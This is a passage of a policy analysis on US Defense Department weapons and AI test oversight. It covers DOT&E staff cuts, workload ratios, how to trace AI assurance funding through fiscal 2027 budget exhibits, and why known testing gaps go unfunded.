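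The May column adds up to 89, well below the 126 authorised positions in press accounts of the same review, possibly because it leaves out units that DOT&E later abolished. By January 2026 the office had 50% more civilian positions than Hegseth had ordered, but the new ones went mostly to space and cyber. Cyber assessment was one position short of its old strength, while land warfare had lost 14 of its 19. Someone who looked only at the total would think that every area had recovered to about half its former size.

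Action officers told GAO that the cuts had left them with more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The first problem is a shortage of people, and the second is a shortage of skills. They named electronic warfare as one area that lacked expertise. An expert on armoured vehicles who is assigned a jamming system can read its test plan but may not notice that it leaves out the most important threat.

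The remaining staff also lost working time. When the department stopped IDA's work, action officers lost access to its central store of test data for about two months. Some of them were trying to take over programmes from colleagues who had just left, so they needed the data more than usual. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. A staffing estimate that assumed 200 productive days per person would have been too high for that year.

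A headcount also leaves out rank. The office lost its senior executive deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals, and gave their duties to action officers on top of their existing jobs. A tester who finds a flaw has to persuade a programme's leaders to accept a delay or pay for a fix, and those leaders may find a junior official easier to ignore. DOT&E's director told GAO that he was working to turn the deputy roles into senior supervisory posts, though still below executive rank.

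Action officers warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, meaning faults that no test report records. For example, the drone software might miss launchers under a certain type of netting. If a report documents this fault, officers can check the terrain themselves, but otherwise they will probably assume there are no launchers when the software shows none.

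GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with such a fault because of the cuts. Much of its evidence for the risk comes from action officers, who know the work best but would also benefit from a larger office. Their account is still credible because the position data and the interruption at IDA support it. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing to do what Congress expects, and whether the department needs its own store of test data.

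### Programmes per person

DOT&E keeps an oversight list of the programmes whose operational or live-fire testing it follows. The law requires the list to include major programmes, and DOT&E can add others (POGO, *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*). The list had 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before.

Dividing programmes by people gives a rough measure of workload. The same list of 173 programmes gives about 1.8 per person before the cut (173 ÷ 94) and 3.8 afterwards (173 ÷ 45). Other reasonable ways to calculate the ratio give very different answers.

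| What is counted | Programmes | People | Programmes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the cut, 2025 list | 173 | 94 | 1.8 |
| Staff after the cut, 2025 list | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |
| Staff before the cut, 2024 list | 265 | 94 | 2.8 |
| January 2026, if all 15 military posts are filled | 173 | 60 | 2.9 |
| Staff and contractors before the cut, 2025 list | 173 | 194 to 294 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

By January 2026, the ratio was almost back to where it had been with the 2024 list, because the office had regained some staff and dropped about a third of its programmes. The workload per person had hardly changed, but removing a programme from the list reduces the workload without producing any evidence about that programme.

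It is unclear how many programmes left the list because of the staff cuts. GAO found several reasons for the removals, including finished testing, cancellations, mergers and DOT&E's own decision that oversight was no longer necessary. Only the last would suggest that the office was reducing its work to fit its smaller staff. POGO counts only the programmes marked for operational testing, which fell from 251 to 152. One of those dropped was the Army's new XM7 rifle, which stayed on the list for live-fire testing, so not every programme that remained on the list got the same oversight as before.

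Including contractors changes the comparison most. If the office had lost all of them and got none back, its programmes per person would have risen at least fourfold. The true increase is probably smaller, because the interruption at IDA lasted about two months.

The ratio also treats every programme as the same amount of work and every person as equally able to do it. A fighter aircraft with thousands of requirements and a small software tool each count as one programme. The staff figures include administrators, who do not assess weapons. To apply the ratio to AI, an analyst would need to know how many of the 173 programmes contain machine learning and how many action officers can judge a test of it.

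The oversight list omits most efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding that skips many of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these efforts, but by February 2026 it was following only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times. Action officers feared that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law does not explicitly put these efforts under DOT&E's oversight, so the omission of the other 95 or so does not prove a staff shortage. An estimate of DOT&E's workload should still include them.

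### The missing workforce studies

Findings from two official studies could replace these rough ratios. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E said it planned to study the department's whole test workforce to identify the effects of recent staff cuts and any gaps in expertise in emerging technology and the most important areas of warfare. By June 2026 it was also analysing its own workforce and workload in response to an inquiry from Congress.

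The department-wide study matters more for AI because most testers work for the services. The argument that the services will test anyway depends on whether they have kept enough qualified people, and GAO's review of a single oversight office cannot show whether they have. A useful study would count people in the services and CDAO by skill, including contractors, and compare those counts with what planned tests require.

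Congress directed DOT&E to report, within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Norcross argued that the department was not meeting this requirement. They asked for the workload analysis once it is complete, the criteria for removing programmes from the list, and a plan to replace the lost expertise.

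More money would not necessarily fix the shortage. Hegseth's order limited the number of positions, and an office cannot use extra salary money to hire beyond that limit. The later rise to 45 civilian positions shows that the department can relax the limit. Anyone proposing more AI testers should therefore ask for authorised positions as well as money, and say which skills the positions require.

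Outsiders now have less information about weapons testing. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a defence access card, which the government issues only after a background check. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that critics suspect an attempt to avoid scrutiny while spending rises.

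The department's concern is plausible for reports that describe faults in particular weapons. It is much less convincing for a count of testers by skill, which would reveal little about how to defeat a weapon. The department could publish that count and keep the weapon assessments restricted.

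## Tracing assurance money through the budget documents

The Pentagon's old test reports now require an access card, but anyone can still read its budget request. The request shows fairly clearly which test offices would get more money and which would get less. How much of that money would go to testing AI is a lot harder to work out, and takes up most of the effort in this procedure:

1. Search the R-1 for program elements that might pay for assurance.
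2. Read the R-2 for each one to find out what the money buys.
3. Label the line "assurance" if it pays mainly for evidence about AI systems, "mixed" if it may pay for such evidence along with other things, and "other" if it pays for none.
4. Check whether money has moved from one line to another.
5. Compare what the department requested, what Congress enacted and what the department spent.

The worked example compares fiscal 2026 totals with the fiscal 2027 request, using the R-1 that the Department of War published in April 2026.

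### Searching the R-1

A search for "AI" finds Acquisition Integration and Interoperability (AI2), a line that grows from $13.4 million to $668.6 million and, judging by its title, concerns purchasing. A search for "testing" finds a $34.4 million line for research on "Enlistment, Testing and Evaluation", which belongs to the department's personnel agency and presumably pays for tests of recruits. Someone who relied on these searches would count about $703 million that probably has nothing to do with testing AI.

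Keyword searches also miss important lines. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would get $54.6 billion, has neither term in its title. DARPA's AIQ, SABER and ASIMOV programmes don't appear by name, because the R-1 lists only broad program elements. Most of DARPA's program elements are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while SABER's first contract was worth $3.9 million.

It therefore helps to search by organisation as well, going through all the lines of each office that does assurance work, whatever the lines are called. The letters at the end of a program element's number show which organisation runs it. "OTE" marks DOT&E, "E" marks DARPA, and "D8Z" marks the Office of the Secretary of Defense, whose lines include those of TRMC and CDAO.

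The search should also cover every budget activity, because looking only in 6.6, which holds the test ranges, would miss the largest test line in the R-1. That line, Test and Evaluation Science and Technology, is in 6.3, advanced technology development. At $3.8 billion, it is more than a fifth of the Pentagon's 6.3 request. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department counts 6.1 to 6.3 as its science and technology budget.

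### Finding out what a line buys

The department publishes its R-2s in separate books for different organisations. The volume numbers can change between years, so searching by organisation name is safer. Volume 5 of 5 was DOT&E's book in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024), but the Joint Staff's in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026).

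An R-2 usually begins with a general description that gives very little indication of what the money will fund. In its 2023 R-2 for Test and Evaluation Science and Technology, the Office of the Secretary of Defense promised to exploit new technologies, move them from laboratories to testers, and use industry's advances in equipment, modelling and networking. That could cover a simulator for drone software or an antenna for a missile range. The amounts for each project, later in the 34-page document, are more useful, as are the notes explaining why a project's funding rose or fell.

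HigherGov, a commercial website, summarises R-2s from earlier budgets in enough detail for a first sorting. DOT&E has had three budget lines. One funds live-fire work on the survivability of crewed platforms and the lethality of conventional munitions, according to HigherGov's *Live Fire Test and Evaluation*. Another funds improvements to test policy, processes and methods across the department, according to HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses*. The third is the office's main oversight line.

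Money in that main line is easy to mislabel. HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation* mentions a survey of laboratories, universities and companies to find ways of automating red teams with AI. Such AI helps testers attack other systems. It may well be worth buying, but it produces no evidence about whether drone software can recognise a launcher. An analyst should check whether each mention of AI in an R-2 refers to the thing under test or to a tool for testing something else.

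| Line | What it mainly buys | Label |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's main line | Oversight of operational tests | Mixed |
| DOT&E's live-fire line | Evidence on survivability and lethality | Other |
| DOT&E's activities and analyses line | Test policy, processes and methods | Mixed |
| Development Test and Evaluation | Advice and independent assessments during development | Mixed |
| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | New technology for testing weapons of all kinds | Mixed |
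| Central Test and Evaluation Investment | Test facilities and equipment | Mixed |
| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | Connections between test sites | Mixed |

None of these lines funds only AI assurance. The labels are also provisional, because the summaries describe earlier years and a service or agency can change what a line buys without changing its title. For a mixed line, the analyst has to estimate the share that concerns AI and should give a low and a high figure. The low figure counts only projects that explicitly test AI or autonomy. The high figure adds projects that could serve AI along with other systems. For example, one project in HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology* tries to fit more test data into the available radio spectrum. The army would need a similar project to fly three drones at once over the winter range.

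### The fiscal 2027 request

The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. "Regular" money comes from the annual appropriations act, and the 2026 reconciliation money comes from the 2025 law.

| Line | 2025 | 2026 regular | 2026 reconciliation | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense (DOT&E's account) | 348.7 | 336.1 | 0 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
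| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | 304.6 | 961.1 | 713.0 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Central Test and Evaluation Investment | 803.8 | 807.5 | 0 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192.3 | 189.7 | 250.0 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Development Test and Evaluation | 36.2 | 37.0 | 0 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| Live Fire Testing (new line) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 0 | 0 | 225.9 | 225.9 | 54,599.7 |

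DOT&E's account would lose two thirds of its money, a year after the order to cut the office's staff. The live-fire line would fall from $108.1 million to $11.0 million, and the main line from $151.5 million to $101.4 million. The line for test policy and methods, which had $76.5 million, has no request. This last loss is probably the most serious for AI, because methods are what AI testers most obviously lack. The live-fire cut is larger, but live-fire tests have little to do with software.

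General test investment would grow far more than oversight would shrink. The six test lines together would rise 63%, from $3,294 million to $5,379 million. Test and Evaluation Science and Technology accounts for more than the entire increase, because the other five lines together would fall by about 5%.

Even that last figure depends on which columns the analyst compares. Regular funding for the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability rises by 24%, but its total falls by almost half because the 2026 total includes $250.0 million from the reconciliation law. Without reconciliation money, the five lines rise by 13% instead of falling by 5%. Both calculations are correct. Including the reconciliation money shows the change in what the test community would have available to spend, while excluding it shows the change in the department's regular commitment.

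The reconciliation figures are also tentative. Congress usually publishes tables that tie an appropriations act to individual budget lines, but it did not do so for the 2025 reconciliation law, which provided much of its money for broad purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The R-1 column is therefore titled "Spend Plan". The $250.0 million is what the department planned to give this line, and the plan may have changed since.

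The services have their own test lines, which mostly change less. The Army's line for test ranges and facilities rises from $436.7 million to $469.7 million. Its line for major test investment drops from $313.7 million to $106.1 million, but $184.2 million of the earlier figure was reconciliation money. Two Navy lines for automated testing and retesting fall from a combined $145.6 million to $105.7 million. They deserve a closer look because a programme that retrains its model every month can't practically repeat every test by hand. The R-2s would need to be checked for whether the Navy's tools work on machine learning.

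### How much of the growth is for AI

The request for Test and Evaluation Science and Technology is $2,160 million above the 2026 total. Testing of AI and autonomy would get $108 million if it received a twentieth of the increase, and $1,080 million if it received half. The R-1 has only one row for the whole line, so an analyst can't tell from it how much of the increase would go to AI testing, or whether any would.

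The fiscal 2027 R-2 should narrow the range, because it has to show funding by project. The analyst should look first for the Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test project, to which Congress added $76.25 million in fiscal 2023, and then for the projects that compete with it, especially those for hypersonic weapons. These weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and need special wind tunnels, sensors and flight tests.

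Older R-2s are not a reliable guide to how the line is divided today. In its R-2 of May 2017, the Office of the Secretary of Defense put high-speed systems at $34.6 million out of $89.3 million for fiscal 2016, or 39% of the line. A year later their share was about 19%, though the total had hardly changed. A ten-year-old percentage is therefore not a sound basis for dividing a line that is now 43 times as large. The R-2's forecasts are also a poor guide to the size of today's request, since it projected that the line would reach $102.3 million in 2022.

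DOT&E's account would lose $223.8 million, about 10% of what Test and Evaluation Science and Technology would gain. So even without the R-2, we know that if more than about a tenth of the gain goes to AI, the new money for AI test technology will exceed DOT&E's entire loss. That money still wouldn't replace what DOT&E does. A better simulator helps the army's testers produce evidence about the drone software, but someone outside the programme still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

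### Following money between lines

The R-1 contains some clues as to whether the work on a shrinking line has stopped or its money has moved.

The clearest sign that a programme has moved within the budget is its program element number appearing under a different budget activity. The Space Force's Evolved Strategic SATCOM, a communications satellite programme, has $1,111.6 million under budget activity 4 in 2026 and nothing there in 2027. Its program element number appears instead under activity 5, with a 2027 request for $1,838.7 million. The programme has moved to a later stage of development, and its funding has grown.

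DOT&E's live-fire line has a similar clue in its number, 0605131OTE. A new $9.0 million line, Live Fire Testing, is numbered 0605131D8Z. Only the letters for the organisation differ, so the department seems to be moving some live-fire work from DOT&E to another part of the Secretary's office. An analyst who missed this would slightly overstate the cut, because the new line offsets only 9% of the $97.1 million that DOT&E's line loses. The change of office may matter more than the amount, because Congress created DOT&E to be independent of the officials who develop weapons.

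Similar titles are weaker evidence. The Space Force's line for major test investment drops from $196.0 million to $65.7 million, while a new line called Operational Test & Training Infrastructure appears with $265.2 million. The first line alone shows a two-thirds cut. Including the new line, on the assumption that all the missing money moved there, gives a net increase of $135.0 million, but part of the new line is for training.

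It also helps to check the total one level up, because a blank line may mean that the money has moved to another line. DARPA reorganised its budget for 2026, replacing all 13 of its 2025 research lines with eight new ones. The old lines are blank in 2026, but DARPA's regular funding falls only from $4,409.0 million to $4,321.5 million.

The same check is less reassuring for the Army's three dedicated AI research lines, which rose from $52.0 million in 2025 to $68.2 million in 2026 but are blank for 2027. The Army's total for basic research, applied research and advanced technology also falls by about 30%, which makes it more likely that some of the AI work ended. But most of the Army's research lines were cut and still kept some funding, while all three AI lines went to zero in the same year, which looks more like a decision to fold AI into other projects. Until someone finds the explanation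 in an R-2, we can say only that the Army no longer requests separate money for AI research.

CDAO's budget raises the same problem for work closer to assurance. Responsible AI is the Pentagon's term for its efforts to make sure its use of AI is lawful, ethical and accountable. CDAO's work on it used to come under a small line called CDAO Activities, which had $8.9 million in 2025 and has been blank since. The blank line does not by itself show that the Pentagon stopped paying for responsible AI.

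Other AI lines changed in the same year, however. CDAO's main development line fell from $330.3 million to $14.1 million, Alpha-1 Development Activities rose from $48.5 million to $645.9 million, and a software pilot called Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities appeared with $387.2 million. This looks like a large reorganisation of AI money, and the $8.9 million could easily have moved into one of the bigger lines. If it did, the work no longer has its own line, so officials can cut it without outsiders seeing any change in the R-1. To find out what happened, an analyst can start with the last R-2 for CDAO Activities and then search the newer R-2s for its project names.

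### Comparing requests, laws and spending

DOT&E's fiscal 2026 figures show how a comparison can mislead even when every number is right. HigherGov lists the 2026 request for the live-fire line as $206.1 million, and the R-1 published a year later lists $108.1 million as enacted. Comparing the two makes it look as if Congress cut the request almost in half.

The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* lists a request for $318.1 million in regular money for DOT&E and apparently another $98.0 million through reconciliation. The live-fire line fell short of its total request by exactly $98.0 million, so Congress seems to have approved its regular request in full, while the reconciliation money never reached it. Congress also gave DOT&E's main line $18.0 million more than the department had asked for, which put the office's regular budget 6% above the request.

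The size of the proposed cut for 2027 also depends on the baseline. The request of $112.4 million is $223.8 million below what Congress enacted for 2026 and $303.7 million below what the department had requested for that year. The larger figure fits the saving of more than $300 million a year that Hegseth expected from reorganising DOT&E, but it includes reconciliation money that the office apparently never got.

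After Congress passes an appropriations act, the White House budget office releases the money in a step called apportionment. OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide* publishes the official schedules for this. The 2026 act provided $35,248.9 million for defence-wide research, and another section of it took back $238.0 million, leaving $35,010.9 million. The R-1 gives the same total, so the budget office has accounted for all the money in the account as a whole. An outsider can't tell from the schedule whether a particular test project has received its share.

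The Department of Defense can also move money between budget lines during the year, which it calls reprogramming. Its *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) records the year's approved amounts, which serve as the baseline for these changes. Comparing later reports with this baseline would show whether, for example, officials took money from a test line to pay for something more urgent. These cuts are easy to miss because they change neither the budget request nor the law.

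Actual spending comes last and is the hardest to see. The R-1 has a column of "actuals" for 2025, but all the document's figures are amounts the department had authority to commit, not amounts it paid. Defence-wide research money for 2026 also remains available for new contracts throughout fiscal 2027, so a test project that has spent little after 12 months may just be slow to sign them.

### Misleading ratios

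DOT&E's account equals 0.2% of the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A reader could easily take this to mean that the Pentagon plans to spend one dollar on testing for every $500 it spends on drones.

Only $1.0 billion of the group's request is regular funding, though. The other $53.6 billion depends on a new reconciliation law. That figure matches the amount for the administration's Drone Dominance initiative in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). DOT&E's account equals 11% of the regular funding alone. The comparison also changes if it includes the other test lines.

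| Test money for 2027 | Compared with the group's total | Compared with its regular part |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's account ($112.4 million) | 0.2% | 11% |
| All six test lines ($5,379.0 million) | 9.9% | 538% |

These percentages don't measure how well the department would test its drones. DOT&E oversees tests across all the services but doesn't pay for most of them. The other test lines also serve ships, missiles and aircraft. The group may also pay for tests out of its own line, in which case some of the test money is counted in the denominator.

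Trends in the ratio are just as misleading. DOT&E's account was 149% of the group's budget in 2026, but the ratio collapses within a year, almost entirely because the group's budget grew. If DOT&E had kept its full $336.1 million, the ratio would still have dropped to 0.6%.

The group's budget would be more than 240 times as large as the year before, so it is fair to ask whether testing can keep up. A better ratio for answering that is the cost of testing the group's systems divided by the cost of developing them. The group's line is in budget activity 4, so it should have an R-3 exhibit, which an analyst should look for first. Small or missing test entries in that exhibit would be much more informative than the 0.2% figure.

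### Money that stays hidden

Some programmes list their test money separately, which makes it easy to find. The Missile Defense Agency has a line called Ballistic Missile Defense Test, with a request for $1,065.5 million, and further lines for testing particular parts of the system. The Autonomous Warfare Group has a single line for everything. The R-1 therefore shows a billion dollars for testing missile defences and nothing for testing drones, but part of that difference comes from how the two organisations divide their budgets.

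Test money can also appear in budget lines for other work. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a $500 million request for an office that develops new explosives and propellants. The money would pay for prototypes, simulation tools and modernising how the office tests its materials, but the overview doesn't give an amount for each. If the Pentagon budgets for AI in the same way, an outsider could add up every line with "test" in its title and still miss much of the testing money.

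The R-1 also does not break down classified programmes, which account for $58.7 billion of the 2027 request, or 17% of all research and development. If they spent 1% of that on testing AI, the total would be $587 million, five times DOT&E's whole account, though they may spend much less. Any total an outsider calculates therefore covers only the visible spending. The method works better on a particular system, where the analyst can name a test that the assurance case needs and ask the programme office which budget line funds it.

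### What Congress has enacted for 2027

All the 2027 figures are still requests. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a defence appropriations act. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending largely at the previous year's level, runs until 11 December.

The House Appropriations Committee approved a defence bill in June, the Congressional Research Service reports. Senate appropriators released theirs on 16 November, but by late that month the Senate had not passed any of the 12 regular spending bills, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Akin. To find out whether either committee wants to restore DOT&E's money, an analyst can compare the tables accompanying the two bills with the R-1, line by line.

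Congress has not passed the $350 billion in mandatory money either. Legal 500 reports that members went home before the November elections without a clear plan for it, and the Republicans who would have to pass it lose control of both chambers in January. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, has said Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Senate’s CR Has Ship Construction Exemption, Forgoes White House’s Battleship, Munitions Requests*. The Senate's bill would move $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the regular defence budget, so some of the programmes may be funded that way.

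This matters much more for the autonomy group than for the test lines. About 98% of the group's request is mandatory money, while the request for the six test lines is all regular money. If the mandatory money never arrives and Congress adds nothing in its place, the group will get at most the $1.0 billion requested as regular money. The drone programme that seemed to outgrow the test budget would then be much smaller, and an estimate of test needs based on $54.6 billion would be far too high.

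The delay could also give DOT&E more money in six months than the department requested for the whole year. In late November the White House budget office sent Congress a list of exceptions for a stopgap running until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If DOT&E were funded at the 2026 rate until then, it would receive about $168 million, though the department could choose to spend less.

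Test technology would have the opposite problem. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains that a stopgap generally prevents agencies from starting new programmes and keeps most existing ones at last year's rate. At its regular 2026 rate, Test and Evaluation Science and Technology would get about $480 million in six months, a quarter of what the request implies. The exceptions Akin describes are for areas such as submarines, munitions and missile defence, and none covers testing. A project to build a test range for AI agents might therefore have to wait until spring even if both parties support it, and a full-year stopgap might delay it until at least October 2027.

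## Why known gaps go unfunded

A stopgap funding law can delay test money for months, but some gaps have lasted for years. DOT&E has asked for better resources to test AI since at least fiscal 2022. Six causes could explain why officials leave such gaps open, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Possible cause | How it leaves assurance work unfunded | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
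| Managers answer for cost and schedule | They involve testers late, so nobody budgets for what the tests need | Good on late involvement, weaker on the effect on budgets |
| Shared tools have no owner | Each programme waits for another to pay | Fairly good, mostly from officials' accounts |
| Prevented failures leave no trace | The cost of a test is visible, but its benefit is not | Plausible only |
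| Budgets are slower than AI models | Money arrives for a need that has changed | Good on the delay, weaker on its effect on AI testing |
| Operating money is short | Software and its upkeep compete with training and maintenance | Good on the shortage, plausible only on testing |
| Offices that see gaps do not control the money | They have to persuade the services to pay | Good for military technology in general, indirect for assurance |

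### Managers who answer for cost and schedule

A programme manager has to deliver a system by a set date and within a set budget. If a drone programme is already three months late, its manager has little reason to welcome winter trials that might reveal a fault and add another six months. But if the programme signs its main contract before testers have explained what they need, the contract may not give them access to the developer's data, and the budget won't include money to buy that access later.

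GAO documented this late involvement of testers in its December 2025 review of weapons testing, which looked at eight programmes. Officials from nearly half of them said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, the document that sets out how a programme will develop and buy its system. Some programmes formed a test team only after they had written the strategy. Air Force testers said that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

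Navy operational testers told GAO that most programmes contact them readily, but that others delay while they work through technical problems. The testers said the acquisition system gives managers no incentive to come earlier. This is the testers' view of managers' motives, and GAO did not check how superiors judge the managers. GAO also did not compare the test budgets of programmes that involved testers early with those of programmes that didn't, so the link from late involvement to underfunded testing is an inference.

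A manager under pressure will probably drop optional work first, and some AI assurance is optional. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memorandum with six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage verification and continuous monitoring. GAO reviewed how well the department follows them in October 2026. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The results may not be typical, because GAO surveyed so few projects and some were at an early stage.

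### Shared tools without an owner

Suppose a simulator that reproduces snow well enough to test vision models costs $6 million and would save each of eight programmes $1.5 million in test flights. It would save $12 million in total, but no single programme would gain by buying it alone. Five programmes could split the cost at $1.2 million each, and each would save $300,000 overall. But each would save more by waiting for the others to pay, and nobody is responsible for arranging the deal.

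Officials' accounts of digital test tools fit this pattern. They say that testers rely on money from programmes and that TRMC can help only with tools that several services need.

Central money does not always solve the problem. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), a review of how the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering manages military technology, covers the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a programme that paid for experiments useful to several services. Army officials said they were initially led to believe that this was "free money" on top of their research budget. In fiscal 2024 they learned that the Pentagon would offset it with cuts to the services' other research. Navy officials complained that the chosen projects did not always match Navy priorities. The Pentagon proposed cancelling the programme in 2025 because it was no longer a leadership priority. The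 programme funded experiments with new technology, but a service would have the same reason to resist a shared test tool if it had to give up one of its own projects to get it.

Sharing can fail even when it costs very little. The Responsible AI Working Council, where Pentagon organisations are supposed to exchange advice on the tenets, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased, and six of the 10 surveyed said sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets. The council still had no charter stating who was responsible for what.

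### Failures that never happen

If a test finds that drone software misses launchers under netting and the developer fixes the flaw, the budget shows the cost of the test, but no record shows the launchers the army would otherwise have missed.

For example, say winter trials cost $4 million and have a 10% chance of finding a fault. The fault would cost $10 million to fix before fielding and $100 million afterwards. The trials save $9 million on average, more than twice their cost. But in nine programmes out of ten they find nothing and look like a waste of $4 million. In the tenth they still look bad, because the accounts show $4 million for trials, $10 million for repairs and a delay, but not the $100 million that the army avoided spending.

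In the dispute over cutting DOT&E, the Pentagon pointed to savings while critics warned of costly mistakes, Military Times reported. The critics had the harder task because they had to predict what would go wrong. The Pentagon also asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations on testing. GAO agreed that costs matter but did not supply an estimate.

It is plausible that officials cut test money because they cannot see its benefits, but none of this shows that they do. People buy fire insurance even though they see no benefit in most years, and Congress has paid for test ranges for decades. The explanation could be checked by comparing test budgets before and after failures that became public. It would be much more convincing if the money rose after each failure and then gradually fell.

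### Budgets slower than the models

GAO, citing its own 2017 work, reports that funding for a research project can take almost two years to arrive, not counting the planning stage. By then, tests that the army requested for one version of the drone model may not suit the version in use.

Military use of AI can also grow a lot within a single budget cycle. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said the number of AI users at the Pentagon rose from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). An official who planned tests for 80,000 users could not have got more money through the ordinary process before the number of users had grown almost 19-fold.

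The problem extends beyond defence. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) looked at how federal agencies buy AI. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, the six challenges GAO identified include traditional acquisition time frames and contract approaches, as well as early testing and continuous evaluation.

The Pentagon has ways around the delay, but they mainly help get technology into service. One programme, created in fiscal 2022, gives small or non-traditional companies money to start production while they wait for the normal budget. The law behind it lists better testing among its aims, but GAO describes it as paying for products that have finished development. Another programme builds prototypes for urgent needs within 12 to 24 months. A tester who discovers a new problem halfway through development might not qualify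 for either programme.

The process is slow for good reasons. GAO points out that it gives Congress the information it needs for oversight, and a fund that officials could redirect every month would be hard to audit.

The delay explains why money for a new need comes late, but not why a gap has stayed open since fiscal 2022. The department has had time to request and receive money for that gap. Either officials chose to spend the money on something else, or the need kept growing faster than the budget.

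### Competition for operating money

Some military AI never has its own development budget. A headquarters may buy planning software as a yearly subscription and pay for it from operation and maintenance money, which also covers training, flying hours and repairs. When that account runs short, the commander has to choose between software and flying hours. Retesting after an update may also go unfunded, because the same account can fund routine testing of software in service.

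Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that this happened in 2026. He is the chief operating officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to US military commands, and he acknowledges that his company has a commercial interest in the funding he calls for.

He attributes the shortage to the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. The Pentagon's acting comptroller told Congress in May that operations had cost $29 billion so far, a figure the department called incomplete. The head of the Navy said his 2026 budget did not account for the war and the service was already cutting exercises, flying hours and training for recruits. According to Lackey, the budget pressure that normally comes in September, the last month of the fiscal year, had come months early.

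On 24 June the White House asked Congress for emergency money, including $17.3 billion for operating costs. Lackey objects that the request had no dedicated line for AI software. He concedes that some of the general funding might still go to software, but expects commanders to spend it on training and maintenance first.

The statements by the comptroller and the head of the Navy are good evidence that operating money was short. They don't show that this led commands to buy less AI software, and Lackey names no command that cancelled a tool. He argues for buying software, not for testing it. If commands did cancel subscriptions, they would have fewer systems to test, so the assurance gap might shrink. It would be worse for assurance if a command kept paying for the software but skipped the retest to save money. The evidence doesn't show whether this has happened, but it easily could, because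 users would notice a cancelled subscription by the next morning but might never notice a skipped retest.

Development budgets involve similar choices. Michael said that without the $350 billion the Pentagon wants through reconciliation, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast," according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. He described a trade-off between cheap autonomous weapons and more sophisticated ones. If officials choose the cheap ones, they will need more AI testing from a smaller budget.

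### Offices that see gaps but don't control the money

Michael's office makes policy for developmental testing and supervises TRMC, so it is well placed to notice missing assurance work. But the Army, Navy and Air Force write their own research budgets. If the office thinks a service should spend more on testing AI, it has to persuade that service to budget for it. The service may have other priorities, and the office cannot overrule it.

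GAO traced this weakness to the law. When Congress created the office, its duties included supervising how the department allocates research money. Congress removed that wording in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020. The under secretary also advises the council that validates joint military requirements but cannot make it follow the advice. Congress ordered a study, due by the end of 2022, on strengthening this role, but the department had not completed it as of August 2025.

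The under secretary's office had to lead the prototype of the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders a shared picture of possible targets, because it was unclear which service should lead the work. Its officials told GAO that development would have been simpler if they could have directed a service to take over. They also said they lacked the power to stop the services from paying for overlapping navigation work.

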